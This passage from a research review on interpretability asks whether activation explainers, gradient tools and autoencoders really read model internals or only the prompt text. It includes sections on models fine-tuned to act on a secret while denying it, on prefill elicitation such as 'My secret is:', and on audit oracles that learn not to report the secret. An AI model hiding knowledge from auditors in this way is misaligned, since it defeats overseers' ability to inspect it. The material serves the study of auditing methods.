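| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Activation–token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Nearest example | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Only the two gradient methods produced the gains of 3 to 5 points mentioned earlier. The other four tools scored between 2.3 points below and 0.5 points above the score with examples alone. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either side of most scores, but the differences between methods are probably more certain than that because every method was tested on the same models and examples.

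The plain gradient method measures how strongly the decision would react to a small change in each token. For a token with embedding eₜ, its score is

sₜ = ‖ ∂(logit_yes − logit_no) / ∂eₜ ‖

and a field's score is the sum over its tokens. Relevance patching follows the same idea but changes some of the rules for passing the signal back through the layers. The logit lens converts intermediate activations into next-token scores, as if the model stopped at that layer. Circuit tracing builds a graph of the features that influence each other and the answer.

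Tree voting, a strong text-based baseline, draws 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and predicts by a vote among the rest. It doesn't use the model's internals, but it relies on the fact that the rule is a tree. Relevance patching is 2.6 points ahead of the best text-based method in each column when there is no explanation, 2.4 points behind when the explanation is true and only 0.2 points ahead when it is false. Plain gradients beat tree voting only when there is no explanation, by 0.8 points. The language model that inferred rules from the gradients wasn't told to expect a tree, so combining gradients with tree voting might do better than either.

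The tools help more when there are few examples. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching scores about 10 points higher than the examples alone when explanations are absent or false.

They also identify the fields in a rule better than they predict its decisions. On a measure that combines missed fields and false alarms, relevance patching without explanations scores 78.4, compared with 61.6 for the examples alone. Its lead is 16.8 points on this measure but 4.7 points in accuracy, because knowing the fields isn't enough to predict the decisions. A tree of depth four has 16 end points, so ten examples leave at least six of them unobserved. At that depth, every method using a language model scores between 57% and 61%.

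Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It produced 78 variants, and the best gained only 1 to 2 points over relevance patching.

### What the tools were reading

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to individual fields. They used 80 car-buying models and the five fields with only two possible values. They measured how much of the variance in a tool's scores they could explain by knowing which field it was scoring, how much more by also knowing the field's value, and how much more by also knowing whether the field was in the model's rule.

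| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, features weighted by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Only the last column concerns the planted rule. The prompt contains both the fields and their values, so a tool whose scores depend mainly on them is restating the prompt. In one example, the rule was "yes if the car is used", and the listed autoencoder features were for BMW, car models, vehicle safety and the condition of goods. The condition feature would have been active even if the rule had ignored condition, so its presence in the list was not evidence that the rule used condition.

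The gradient methods avoid this problem because they measure how the decision would change if the input changed slightly. Their scores separated models that use a field from models that don't, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.79 for all ten fields. The autoencoder scores were at chance, about 0.50. But computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so an explainer that receives only a saved activation couldn't use these methods.

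### How much information a gain requires

Zhong and colleagues' bound on the gap, given earlier, follows from how the best possible predictor works. Let Z be everything that predictor has without the tool's output W (the examples, the explanation and the new input). Let η(Z) be the probability of a yes given Z. The best predictor chooses the more likely answer, so its accuracy is

½ + 𝔼 |η(Z) − ½|

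Adding W changes the probability to η(Z, W), so accuracy can rise by at most the average size of that change, 𝔼 |η(Z, W) − η(Z)|. Pinsker's inequality limits each change to √(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities. The average of K is the conditional mutual information I, and since the square root of an average is at least the average of the square roots,

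gain ≤ √(I/2), or equivalently I ≥ 2 · gain²

A 5-point gain therefore requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. This is less than 1% of the information in a yes-or-no answer with even odds, which contains ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Because the requirement is so low, the bound is useful mainly for ruling out large gains.

The bound applies to the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 isn't. Tree voting scores 2.1 to 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.1 by making better use of the same examples, with no new information about the model. A tool could likewise raise a language model's score by pointing out something the examples already implied, so a measured gain of 5 points doesn't prove that the tool provided 0.005 nats. The variance figures are better evidence that the gradients carry new information, because they don't depend on a language model's ability to infer rules.

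The main experiment also tests each tool without the model's explanation, while the bound applies to what a tool adds to that explanation. The scores therefore don't measure how much relevance patching would help someone who had already read a true explanation.

### Models that keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models to act on a secret while denying that they know it. One set of models gives hints about a word but never says it. Another answers as if the user were a man or, in some models, a woman. The third follows an extra instruction written in its prompt in Base64, a standard text encoding.

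A small language model, the auditor, tried to uncover each secret from either readings of the target's activations or new text from the target. The most effective text-based methods start the target's reply, or the user's side of the conversation, with words such as "My secret is:" and let the target continue. When users asked directly for the secret, these methods had success rates above 90% for the user's gender and the encoded instruction but mostly failed for the secret word.

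Karvonen and colleagues asked their activation oracles the same direct questions. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so they hadn't learned the secrets. They identified the user's gender 97% of the time. They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the encoded instruction they scored 59%, above the 52% for the best earlier activation-reading method but well below the text-based methods.

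The secret-word task follows the fixed-text design most closely. Each of the 20 models had a different word, so a predictor that saw only the prompt would be right 5% of the time even if it knew all the words. On the gender task, such a predictor would be right half the time.

The encoded instruction is a much weaker test, because the answer is in the prompt. A text-only predictor that can read Base64 could decode it, and Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor that couldn't. They also gave the auditor readings from the untuned models on the same text. These readings helped only on this task, where the untuned model could already decode some Base64, and sometimes hurt on the others.

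In the gender test, an oracle that is right 97% of the time must be getting information from the activations, because the question is the same for both kinds of model and an input-only baseline would be at chance. But text-based methods also uncovered the gender by prompting the target model for new text, so an auditor who can run the model may not need the activations.

Low scores on the secret word don't necessarily mean that the oracle reads activations badly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, so the word may not be in the activations at that moment. Asking the oracle repeatedly can help identify reliable answers. In a similar test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. It was right in 94.3% of the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

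Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test on people with randomly reassigned facts. Their oracles named the right fact about 14% of the time for the openly available models (5% for untrained versions) and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so a name alone would not help much. The fine-tuned models' knowledge was fragile, since they answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time but yes-or-no questions about the same facts only about 55% of the time.

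Another test runs two models on the same text and subtracts their activations, which should cancel out most of what comes from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues gave an original and a fine-tuned model the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the oracle the difference between their activations. The fine-tuned models had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement for dangerous sports.

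An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, slightly better than agents that could only talk to the models. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning. Higher scores required noticing that the model was misaligned, which may have been impossible because most of these models behaved normally outside that subject. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that natural-language autoencoders scored well above a text-only agent on this kind of audit and came within half a point of activation oracles on average.

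### Oracles that learn not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva found in July 2026 that training an oracle on the model it has to audit, rather than on the original model, can make it worse at reporting the audited model's secret. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations and another on the original model's, with the same questions and settings.

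The effect was clearest for models that give hints and whose fine-tuning contained no ordinary conversation:

| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact or closely related |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding another word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Some of the test activations came from replies that contained hints, so the text itself could have helped the oracles. But all three kinds of oracle were tested on the same models and prompts, so the differences in their scores can't be due to the text. For models trained to refuse such questions, all the oracles did worse and their scores differed less.

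The failure was specific to the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the moon oracle did the reverse. A simple classifier could still detect the word inside the oracle.

To locate the problem, Bersia and Gaintseva undid the changes from oracle training a few layers at a time. Undoing them in layers 18–23 restored the word's probability the most, while undoing them in the early layers had no effect or lowered it further. The oracle therefore seems to have learned to stop the word from reaching its output.

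A plausible reason for the blind spot is that the hidden word left a trace in nearly all of the oracle's training activations, whatever the question was. A signal that is always present doesn't help the oracle choose between answers, and naming the word would nearly always have been wrong. If this explanation is right, training one oracle on many models with different secrets might prevent the blind spot, but Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this.

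In a fixed-text test, an explainer can score no better than a baseline that sees only the text, even when the activation contains the answer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar gap in small models whose activations had known contents. A simple classifier could recover certain facts from the activations 55–72% of the time, but the explanations stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Such a classifier is therefore worth running alongside the explainer before concluding that the activation adds nothing.

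### What planted behaviour leaves out

Planted behaviour may be easier to read than behaviour a model acquires in ordinary training. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations, and methods that read activations were unrealistically effective because the activations had become biased towards the secret. They then added at least ten times as much unrelated data. Each model still has only one secret from a single round of fine-tuning, whereas ordinary training changes many behaviours at once. The CHIVE experiments found no benefit from similar tools on behaviour that nobody had planted.

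Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules are still informative, because tools that perform poorly with ten clearly named fields are unlikely to work in a real audit. That is probably right for tools that need clean inputs. But their autoencoders learned features from the original Gemma, which had no such rules, so they may describe behaviour from Gemma's original training better than a rule added later. The researchers mixed general text into the fine-tuning to keep the models closer to the original, but the autoencoders still did not help.

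These tests also require explainers to identify a word, a personal fact, a subject or a decision, rather than predict when a feature is active or what a patch would do. They therefore don't measure how well explainers perform the tasks that Li and colleagues trained them for.

### A proposed patching test

The same principle could be applied to patching. The following design is a proposal, and its difficulty is untested.

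1. Fine-tune perhaps 40 copies of one model on the same facts, with different random seeds and different layers open to change. The copies should give the same answers but may retrieve them in different places.
2. Choose pairs of prompts, like the ones about Paris and Rome, that all the copies answer identically.
3. Run the same patches on every copy. Keep a combination of prompts, token and layers only if the patch clearly changes the answer in half of the copies and clearly leaves it unchanged in the other half.
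4. Train an explainer that starts from the original model on some of the copies, balancing the outcomes again within each group, and test it on the rest. Give it both prompts, both answers, the patch location and the copy's activations from both runs.

A baseline that receives everything except the activations would get identical questions for copies with opposite outcomes, so it would score exactly 50% on the balanced test set, no matter how much information about patching it had. So would the lookup table that matched a trained explainer on Llama's verdicts. An explainer could reliably score higher only by using the activations.

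Researchers could then swap the activations of two copies with opposite outcomes. If the explainer uses the activations to predict the patch's outcome, its prediction should usually switch. To test whether the explainer can name the new answer, researchers could choose patches that lead to different answers in different copies.

The third step may be the hardest. The copies could be so similar that most patches affect them all in the same way, and the remaining cases might be near ties, where a tiny difference decides the answer. Requiring a wide margin between the two most likely answers would remove the near ties but might leave too few cases for training. The selected cases would also be unusual, so a high score would show that an explainer can read something about a patch's effect from activations, but not how often it does so on ordinary patches.

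## What a strong or weak baseline shows about the explainer

When a predictor that sees only text scores about as well as an explainer, it is tempting to conclude that the explainer doesn't read the target's activations. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. A text-only predictor matches the explainer's score.
2. So the task doesn't require activations.
3. So the explainer doesn't use them.
4. So the explainer has learned regularities in the target's behaviour and nothing about its internal computation.

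None of these follows automatically from the one before.

A baseline that roughly matches the explainer can still score lower. Removing the activation lowered even the Qwen3-8B patching explainer's score by about 4 points. Scores that appear tied can also differ slightly. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.6 points and the errors are independent, a significance test would miss a true difference of 1.5 points more than half the time.

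If an explainer and an input-only baseline get the same score, that score can be reached without activations, but a higher one might require them. For example, if both get 60% of the items right, the activations may contain the answers to many of the other 40%, and the explainer may have failed to extract them.

The baseline's success doesn't show how the explainer works, because training rewards a correct prediction equally whichever method produced it. Suppose both predict that the patched model will answer "Italy". The baseline may have relied on the patch being on the word "Italy" in the list of options, while the explainer may have decoded Rome from the vector.

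Contrary to the last step, a text-only predictor can learn about more than behaviour, because the labels in the patching task are results of experiments on the target's internals. Patching the last token of the subject usually changes Llama's answer in the first eight layers and usually doesn't in the last eight. A predictor that has learned this pattern has correct but coarse information about where Llama uses the subject, even though it has never received an activation as input. Its only information about the particular case comes from the text.

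An explainer that ties with the input-only baseline may still read activations, but its score is poor evidence that it does. The more the activations could have improved its predictions, the more a tie suggests that it doesn't read them. Suppose that before the test it seems equally likely that the explainer reads activations and that it doesn't, and that it would tie 90% of the time if it doesn't and 30% of the time if it does. A tie then lowers the probability that it reads them from 50% to 25%. If most answers can be predicted from the text alone, so that an explainer that reads activations would tie 80% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%.

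### Why activations can help although they add no information

A more general objection applies to the whole comparison. As noted earlier, the text X and the target's fixed weights determine the activations A, so for any label Y

I(Y; A | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, Y) = 0 − 0 = 0

where I is Shannon's mutual information and H is entropy. The text also determines the label, since anyone with the weights could run the experiment, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would score 100% from text alone.

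The equation assumes that X includes all the text used to compute the activation and that the weights are the same for every item. In the patching task, X must include the sentence about Rome as well as the one about Paris. If the test uses several fine-tuned copies of a model, the text alone no longer determines the activation, and the information can be greater than zero.

Even when both conditions hold, the comparison is still meaningful for real predictors, which have limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the predictors that have to use it. Let V be the set of predictors allowed, called a predictive family, and let f[x](y) be the probability that predictor f gives to y after seeing x. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can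 reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} 𝔼[ −log f[x](y) ]

The usable information in X is the amount by which seeing X lowers this loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that the family V can reach without any input. The family must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If one of its members can make a prediction, the family must also include a member that makes that prediction whatever the input. Adding an input therefore can't raise the lowest possible loss, so usable information is never negative. If V includes every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's.

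For example, suppose the text is a string of eight random binary digits, the label is whether it has an odd number of ones, and the target computes this label and stores it as a single number in its activation. A logistic regression on the eight digits can do no better than guessing, because the label is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of them. If the regression also receives the activation, it is always right, so the activation adds 1 bit. The activation adds nothing for a predictor that can compute any function of the digits, because that predictor can get the label from the text. It also adds nothing for a predictor too weak to use either input. The activation's contribution can therefore rise and then fall as the predictors become more powerful.

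This is consistent with the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing can't add Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing can still make existing information easier to use.

Hewitt and colleagues extend the definition to information beyond a baseline B:

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A)

Their method, conditional probing, estimates this quantity. For an explainer, B is the text, the question and the patch location. The no-activation explainer estimates the first term and the full explainer estimates the second. Li and colleagues train both with a cross-entropy loss, so the two losses on held-out items would give an estimate in bits. They report accuracies instead of losses, and accuracies don't determine this estimate.

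An estimate of usable information from trained models can be too high or too low, because training may not find the best predictor in the family. The patching explainers scored about a point higher on exact match without the layer number. By definition, an extra input can't hurt the best predictor, so either training found a slightly worse predictor when the layer number was included, or the difference was noise. Training can also fall short for an explainer without activations, which would exaggerate the gap. Hewitt and colleagues point out that usable information doesn't measure how many examples a predictor needs. An activation that lets an explainer learn from a hundredth of the data could therefore have zero usable information.

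In RoBERTa, an older language model, subtracting the baseline's score suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing, which conditions on the baseline, and found that only the part already available in the input embeddings fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations between words, but it made no difference for named entities and sentiment. Someone comparing explainers across layers by their raw scores could likewise conclude that information fades when only the part available from the input does.

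Given this objection, a tie shows only that the activations didn't make prediction easier for predictors of that kind with that amount of training. This is still useful to an auditor who already has a capable model reading the transcript, because the practical question is whether adding the activations helps. A tie doesn't show whether the activations contain the answer in a form that these predictors can't use.

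### Equal scores from different items

An average score doesn't show which items a predictor gets right. Suppose an explainer answers 640 of 1,000 items correctly and its no-activation version answers 599 correctly. These totals are close to the exact-match scores for Qwen3-8B. The number of items both get right could be anywhere from 239 to 599. The two invented cases below have the same gap of 41 items.

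| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 599 | 420 |
| Only the explainer right | 41 | 220 |
| Only the baseline right | 0 | 179 |
| Neither right | 360 | 181 |

With the large overlap, the explainer gets everything the baseline gets, plus 41 more items. The simplest account is that both use the text in much the same way and the activation occasionally helps. With the small overlap, the explainer gets 220 items right that the baseline misses, and misses 179 that the baseline answers from the text alone. If their correct answers were independent, they would both be right on about 383 items, so an overlap of 420 is only slightly more than chance. The explainer and the baseline probably work differently, and the activation could matter for hundreds of items even though the totals differ by only 41.

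The gap is also far less certain with the small overlap, where, by McNemar's test, it would arise by chance about once in 25 trials.

A small overlap between the items the explainer gets right with and without the activation isn't enough to establish that it reads activations, because two training runs of the same explainer also disagree on some items. The right comparison is the overlap between two runs that both receive the activation. If those runs share 430 correct items, an overlap of 420 with the no-activation version is unremarkable, but if they share 600, it is strong evidence that removing the activation changed the explainer's method.

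Shared errors also help show whether the explainer and the baseline use the same method. Two predictors may agree on a correct answer just because it is correct, but they are more likely to share a method if both predict "Egypt" when the patched model outputs "Italy". Even so, an overlap of 599 could arise if the explainer read "Italy" from the vector on every item where the baseline inferred it from the text.

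Probabilities give a finer picture than right and wrong answers. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise V-information, which applies the same idea to single items. Adapted to an explainer, the contribution of the activation aᵢ to item i is

log₂ f₁[bᵢ, aᵢ](yᵢ) − log₂ f₀[bᵢ](yᵢ)

where f₁ is the full explainer, f₀ the no-activation explainer, bᵢ the text and yᵢ the correct answer. If the activation raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.2 to 0.8, it contributes 2 bits. If it lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.25, it contributes −1 bit. An average near zero can hide large contributions in both directions, and the items where the contribution is large are the ones to inspect.

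### A text-only baseline can run the mechanism

"Input-only" describes what a baseline receives, so an input-only baseline can still have knowledge of the target in its weights. For example, a program could contain a copy of the target and the code for activation patching. Given two prompts and a location as text, it would run the experiment and report the result. This program would be input-only, but its perfect score would not show that patching outcomes are only regularities of behaviour.

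A no-activation explainer initialized from the target is somewhere between this program and an ordinary reader of text. It can recompute the target's run on the first prompt but not the patched run, and the evidence described earlier is mixed on whether models use such recomputed states. The explainer's score alone can't show whether it uses them.

The text-only baseline that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used for questions about currencies, dishes and athletes has this problem in a stronger form. The baseline was the same model as the target, and it read the target's input followed by the question. The model can't attend to later text, so the question didn't affect how it processed the input. Apart from any differences in formatting, the baseline computed the same activations on that input as the target and could use them when answering. It tied with the activation-reading method, which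 shows that inserting saved activations gave no advantage over letting the model read the text. The baseline may still have used those activations to answer.

A match with a simple baseline therefore supports a stronger conclusion than a match with a capable one. The lookup table that matched the no-activation explainer on Llama's verdicts can't simulate Llama, so simulation isn't needed to reach that score. A language model from another family is a less decisive baseline because it may have learned similar methods from similar text. But it can't run the target's weights, so its tie with the target's own explainer on edited prompts is better evidence for learned regularities than any result from a near-copy of the target.

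### What a gap can come from

An explainer that beats the baseline has not necessarily read the target's mechanism. If the two had equal training, the activations gave the explainer information the baseline lacked, but that information could just be what a prompt said. In the patching task, for example, the explainer may only learn from the vector that the other prompt was about Rome.

Explainers and their baselines often do not receive equal training. Bauer and colleagues found that an activation oracle explained Qwen3-8B's revisions better than a full-text baseline, but the baseline was an ordinary Qwen3-8B asked the same question. The oracle had trained extensively on questions about a model's state, so part of its lead could come from that training.

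An activation can also contain a cue that predicts the answer without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training string equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires proper nesting. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training, but they split into groups on strings like ")(".

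The researchers could predict which rule a model would follow from its attention patterns on the familiar strings. Some attention heads marked the places where nesting had gone wrong, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. However, disabling the heads showed that some had been suppressing that rule. An explainer could learn to predict each model's behaviour correctly from these patterns. It would beat any text-only predictor, because the strings are the same for every model. But if it explained the behaviour by claiming that the heads implement the nesting rule, it would be wrong about the heads that suppress it.

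Bersia and Gaintseva give a similar warning about their models with hidden words. Simple classifiers identified the word almost perfectly from activations, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But activations from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both training and test data, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the copy. Bersia and Gaintseva take the result on unrelated requests as evidence that fine-tuning leaves a lasting trace, not that the model is using the word at that moment.

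A larger gap can accompany less trustworthy explanations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) studied natural-language autoencoders. As standard training went on, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the target's behaviour, but they also contained more unsupported details. An alternative method, which models the range of activations compatible with a description, kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. A gap in prediction accuracy is therefore evidence about the descriptions as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence in them is true.

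### Same behaviour, different mechanism

A text-only predictor that has seen only a target's inputs and outputs cannot distinguish between two models that behave identically. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built an example from two networks of four noisy binary units. In one, the units are connected in loops and the input reaches the output through all the other units. The other is a chain, where the input travels along a single path. After two steps, both networks give each output with exactly the same probability for each input.

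The study measures how well an experiment can establish a claim by an information distance, D*. This is the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest mechanism for which the claim is false, with the trials allocated as well as possible. To establish the claim with an error probability of at most α, an experimenter needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. If the experimenter can only set the input and read the output after two steps, D* is zero for the claim that distinguishes the two networks, so no number of trials is enough. Recording one unit inside the network gives about 0.18 nats per trial, and odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

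Trained networks differ in similar ways. He and colleagues looked for the smallest group of components that carries the answer to a task. They replaced the group's activations with those from another input and counted how often the output changed to match that input. They considered a group large enough if this happened more than 90% of the time.

| Networks | Accuracy on the task | Smallest sufficient group |
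|---|---|---|
| 30 small recurrent networks, odd or even number of ones | 100% | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small, choosing the right name | 98.9–99.8% | 3 attention heads |
| Five retrained versions of GPT-2 small, same task | 98.9–99.8% | 2 attention heads |
| Three sizes of one model family, recalling capitals | At least 99.9% | 2 heads at 1.5 billion parameters, 3 at 0.5 and 3 billion |

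The accuracy range for GPT-2 covers all six models together. The last row is similar to the Paris and Rome example. Three models name capitals almost perfectly but differ in the number of attention heads needed to switch the answer, and observing their answers would not reveal this difference.

These counts can exaggerate how different the models are. If the best pair of heads works 91% of the time in one model and 89% in another, the first model needs two heads and the second needs three, even though the models may be nearly alike. In one language model, the count at a stricter threshold of 95% rose from two to three and fell back during the second half of training.

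A text-only baseline can predict patching outcomes well when it has been trained on earlier patches. The baseline in those experiments learned from thousands of patches on the same target, which gave it evidence about the mechanism that behaviour alone doesn't provide. The limit on text-only prediction applies when a predictor has to say how one model differs from another that behaves the same way. Most tests of explainers use a single target, so they don't measure this ability.

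### Tests that separate the explanations

The table lists four tests that help to distinguish an explainer that works from text from one that reads activations.

| Test | Expected if the explainer uses only text | Expected if it reads the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, different activation | The same answer | An answer that changes with the activation |
| Item-by-item agreement | Much the same errors as the no-activation explainer | More disagreement than between two runs of the same explainer |
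| A new kind of intervention | No lead over the baseline | A lead that persists |
| Models with the same behaviour but different mechanisms | The same answer for every model | Answers that differ correctly between models |

#### Mismatched activations

The most direct test changes the activation and keeps the text fixed. The fall in accuracy with shuffled vectors can mislead, as explained earlier, so in the patching task it is better to supply a vector with a known outcome of its own:

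1. Patch the Paris prompt at one location with a vector from a sentence about Rome, then with one from a sentence about Madrid, and record both results.
2. Keep the item if the results differ, for example "Italy" and "Spain".
3. Give the explainer the same prompt and location with each vector in turn.
4. Check each prediction against the result for the vector supplied.

If the explainer switches from "Italy" to "Spain", it uses the vector. If it gives the same answer twice, it relies on the text. If its answer fits neither result, the vector may have disrupted its prediction.

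An explainer that switches its prediction correctly could still have done so by recovering the word "Madrid" and inferring Spain. To check this, researchers could select pairs where the patch from Rome changes the answer and the patch from Madrid doesn't. Knowing the two cities would then help little, and the explainer would need some information about how strongly each vector affects the target.

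The choice of wrong vectors for a control matters. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) used several controls while moving activations between models. Random vectors of the right size reduced accuracy to zero, so matching the size wasn't enough to preserve accuracy. Vectors from other items were also destructive, but 13 of the 396 items had no other item with the same prompt length, so the shuffle gave them their own vectors back. Leaving those items out didn't change the conclusion, but a shuffle with many such cases would make an explainer seem less dependent on the vector than it is.

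Versions of this test exist for trained explainers, although not for the tasks discussed most here. Torrielli and colleagues ran their secret-word experiment with four base models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, using explainers that had seen only the original models' activations. Bersia and Gaintseva had their models write controlled text that revealed little about the hidden word. An oracle trained on the original model still recovered the word well from models that had learned to give hints.

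Chen did the equivalent for feature descriptions by giving a simulator shuffled ones. The simulator did better with the correct description on 46 of 49 features. This tests whether the simulator uses a description, but not whether the explainer used the vector to write it.

For the patching task, Li and colleagues report no test with mismatched vectors.

#### Agreement on individual items

The data needed to compare individual items probably exist already. Li and colleagues used paired significance tests, which require a score for each item, but they don't report how much the results of the full explainer and its no-activation version overlap. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also used paired tests but report mainly averages. In the experiments with edited prompts, the tools changed some of the predictor's answers without improving its accuracy, so equal scores didn't mean that the predictor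 had ignored the activations.

#### Transfer to new vectors and interventions

An explainer that has learned where patches usually matter should do poorly when that pattern changes, for example when researchers patch different groups of layers or add a vector to a state instead of replacing it. Published tests mostly change the vectors. For example, Li and colleagues tested their feature explainers on full activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target model's depth. The oracles also did well at 33% and 66%, but much worse at 10% and below.

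An explainer's transfer is hard to interpret without a baseline tested on the same change. If early patches at the subject usually matter under both kinds of intervention, a text-only predictor will transfer too. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the mechanism itself may work differently on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the effect of disabling a head on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones. An explainer could therefore be right about the effect on familiar strings but lack the information to predict the effect on unfamiliar ones.

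#### Models matched in behaviour

Nobody appears to have tested trained explainers on models that behave alike but compute differently. The networks of He and colleagues would be a natural starting point because the researchers know how many components carry the answer in each. An explainer could receive activations from one of these networks and predict whether two heads are enough to switch its answer. If the group sizes were balanced, a text-only predictor would perform at chance.

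Six versions of GPT-2 are too few for this, since an explainer could memorise which is which. The 270 models of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues are enough to hold some back for testing, and they behave almost identically on familiar strings. Researchers should ask the explainer what happens to these models when a particular head is disabled, because it could predict the rule a model follows from a pattern that doesn't cause the model to follow it.

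Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest an easier version, in which one chooses inputs that the explainer's original model and the target answer differently, then checks whether the target's activations move the explainer towards the target's answer. This would show whether the explainer reports the target's knowledge or that of its original model, but not how the target arrives at its answer, since an activation late in the network may already contain the answer.

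Haklay and colleagues propose another way to check descriptions of components, by testing whether components with the same described role are functionally interchangeable. A description can fail this check even if it agrees with the published account, so memorising the literature isn't enough to pass. To be tested this way, a trained explainer would have to describe whole components, such as attention heads, instead of single vectors.
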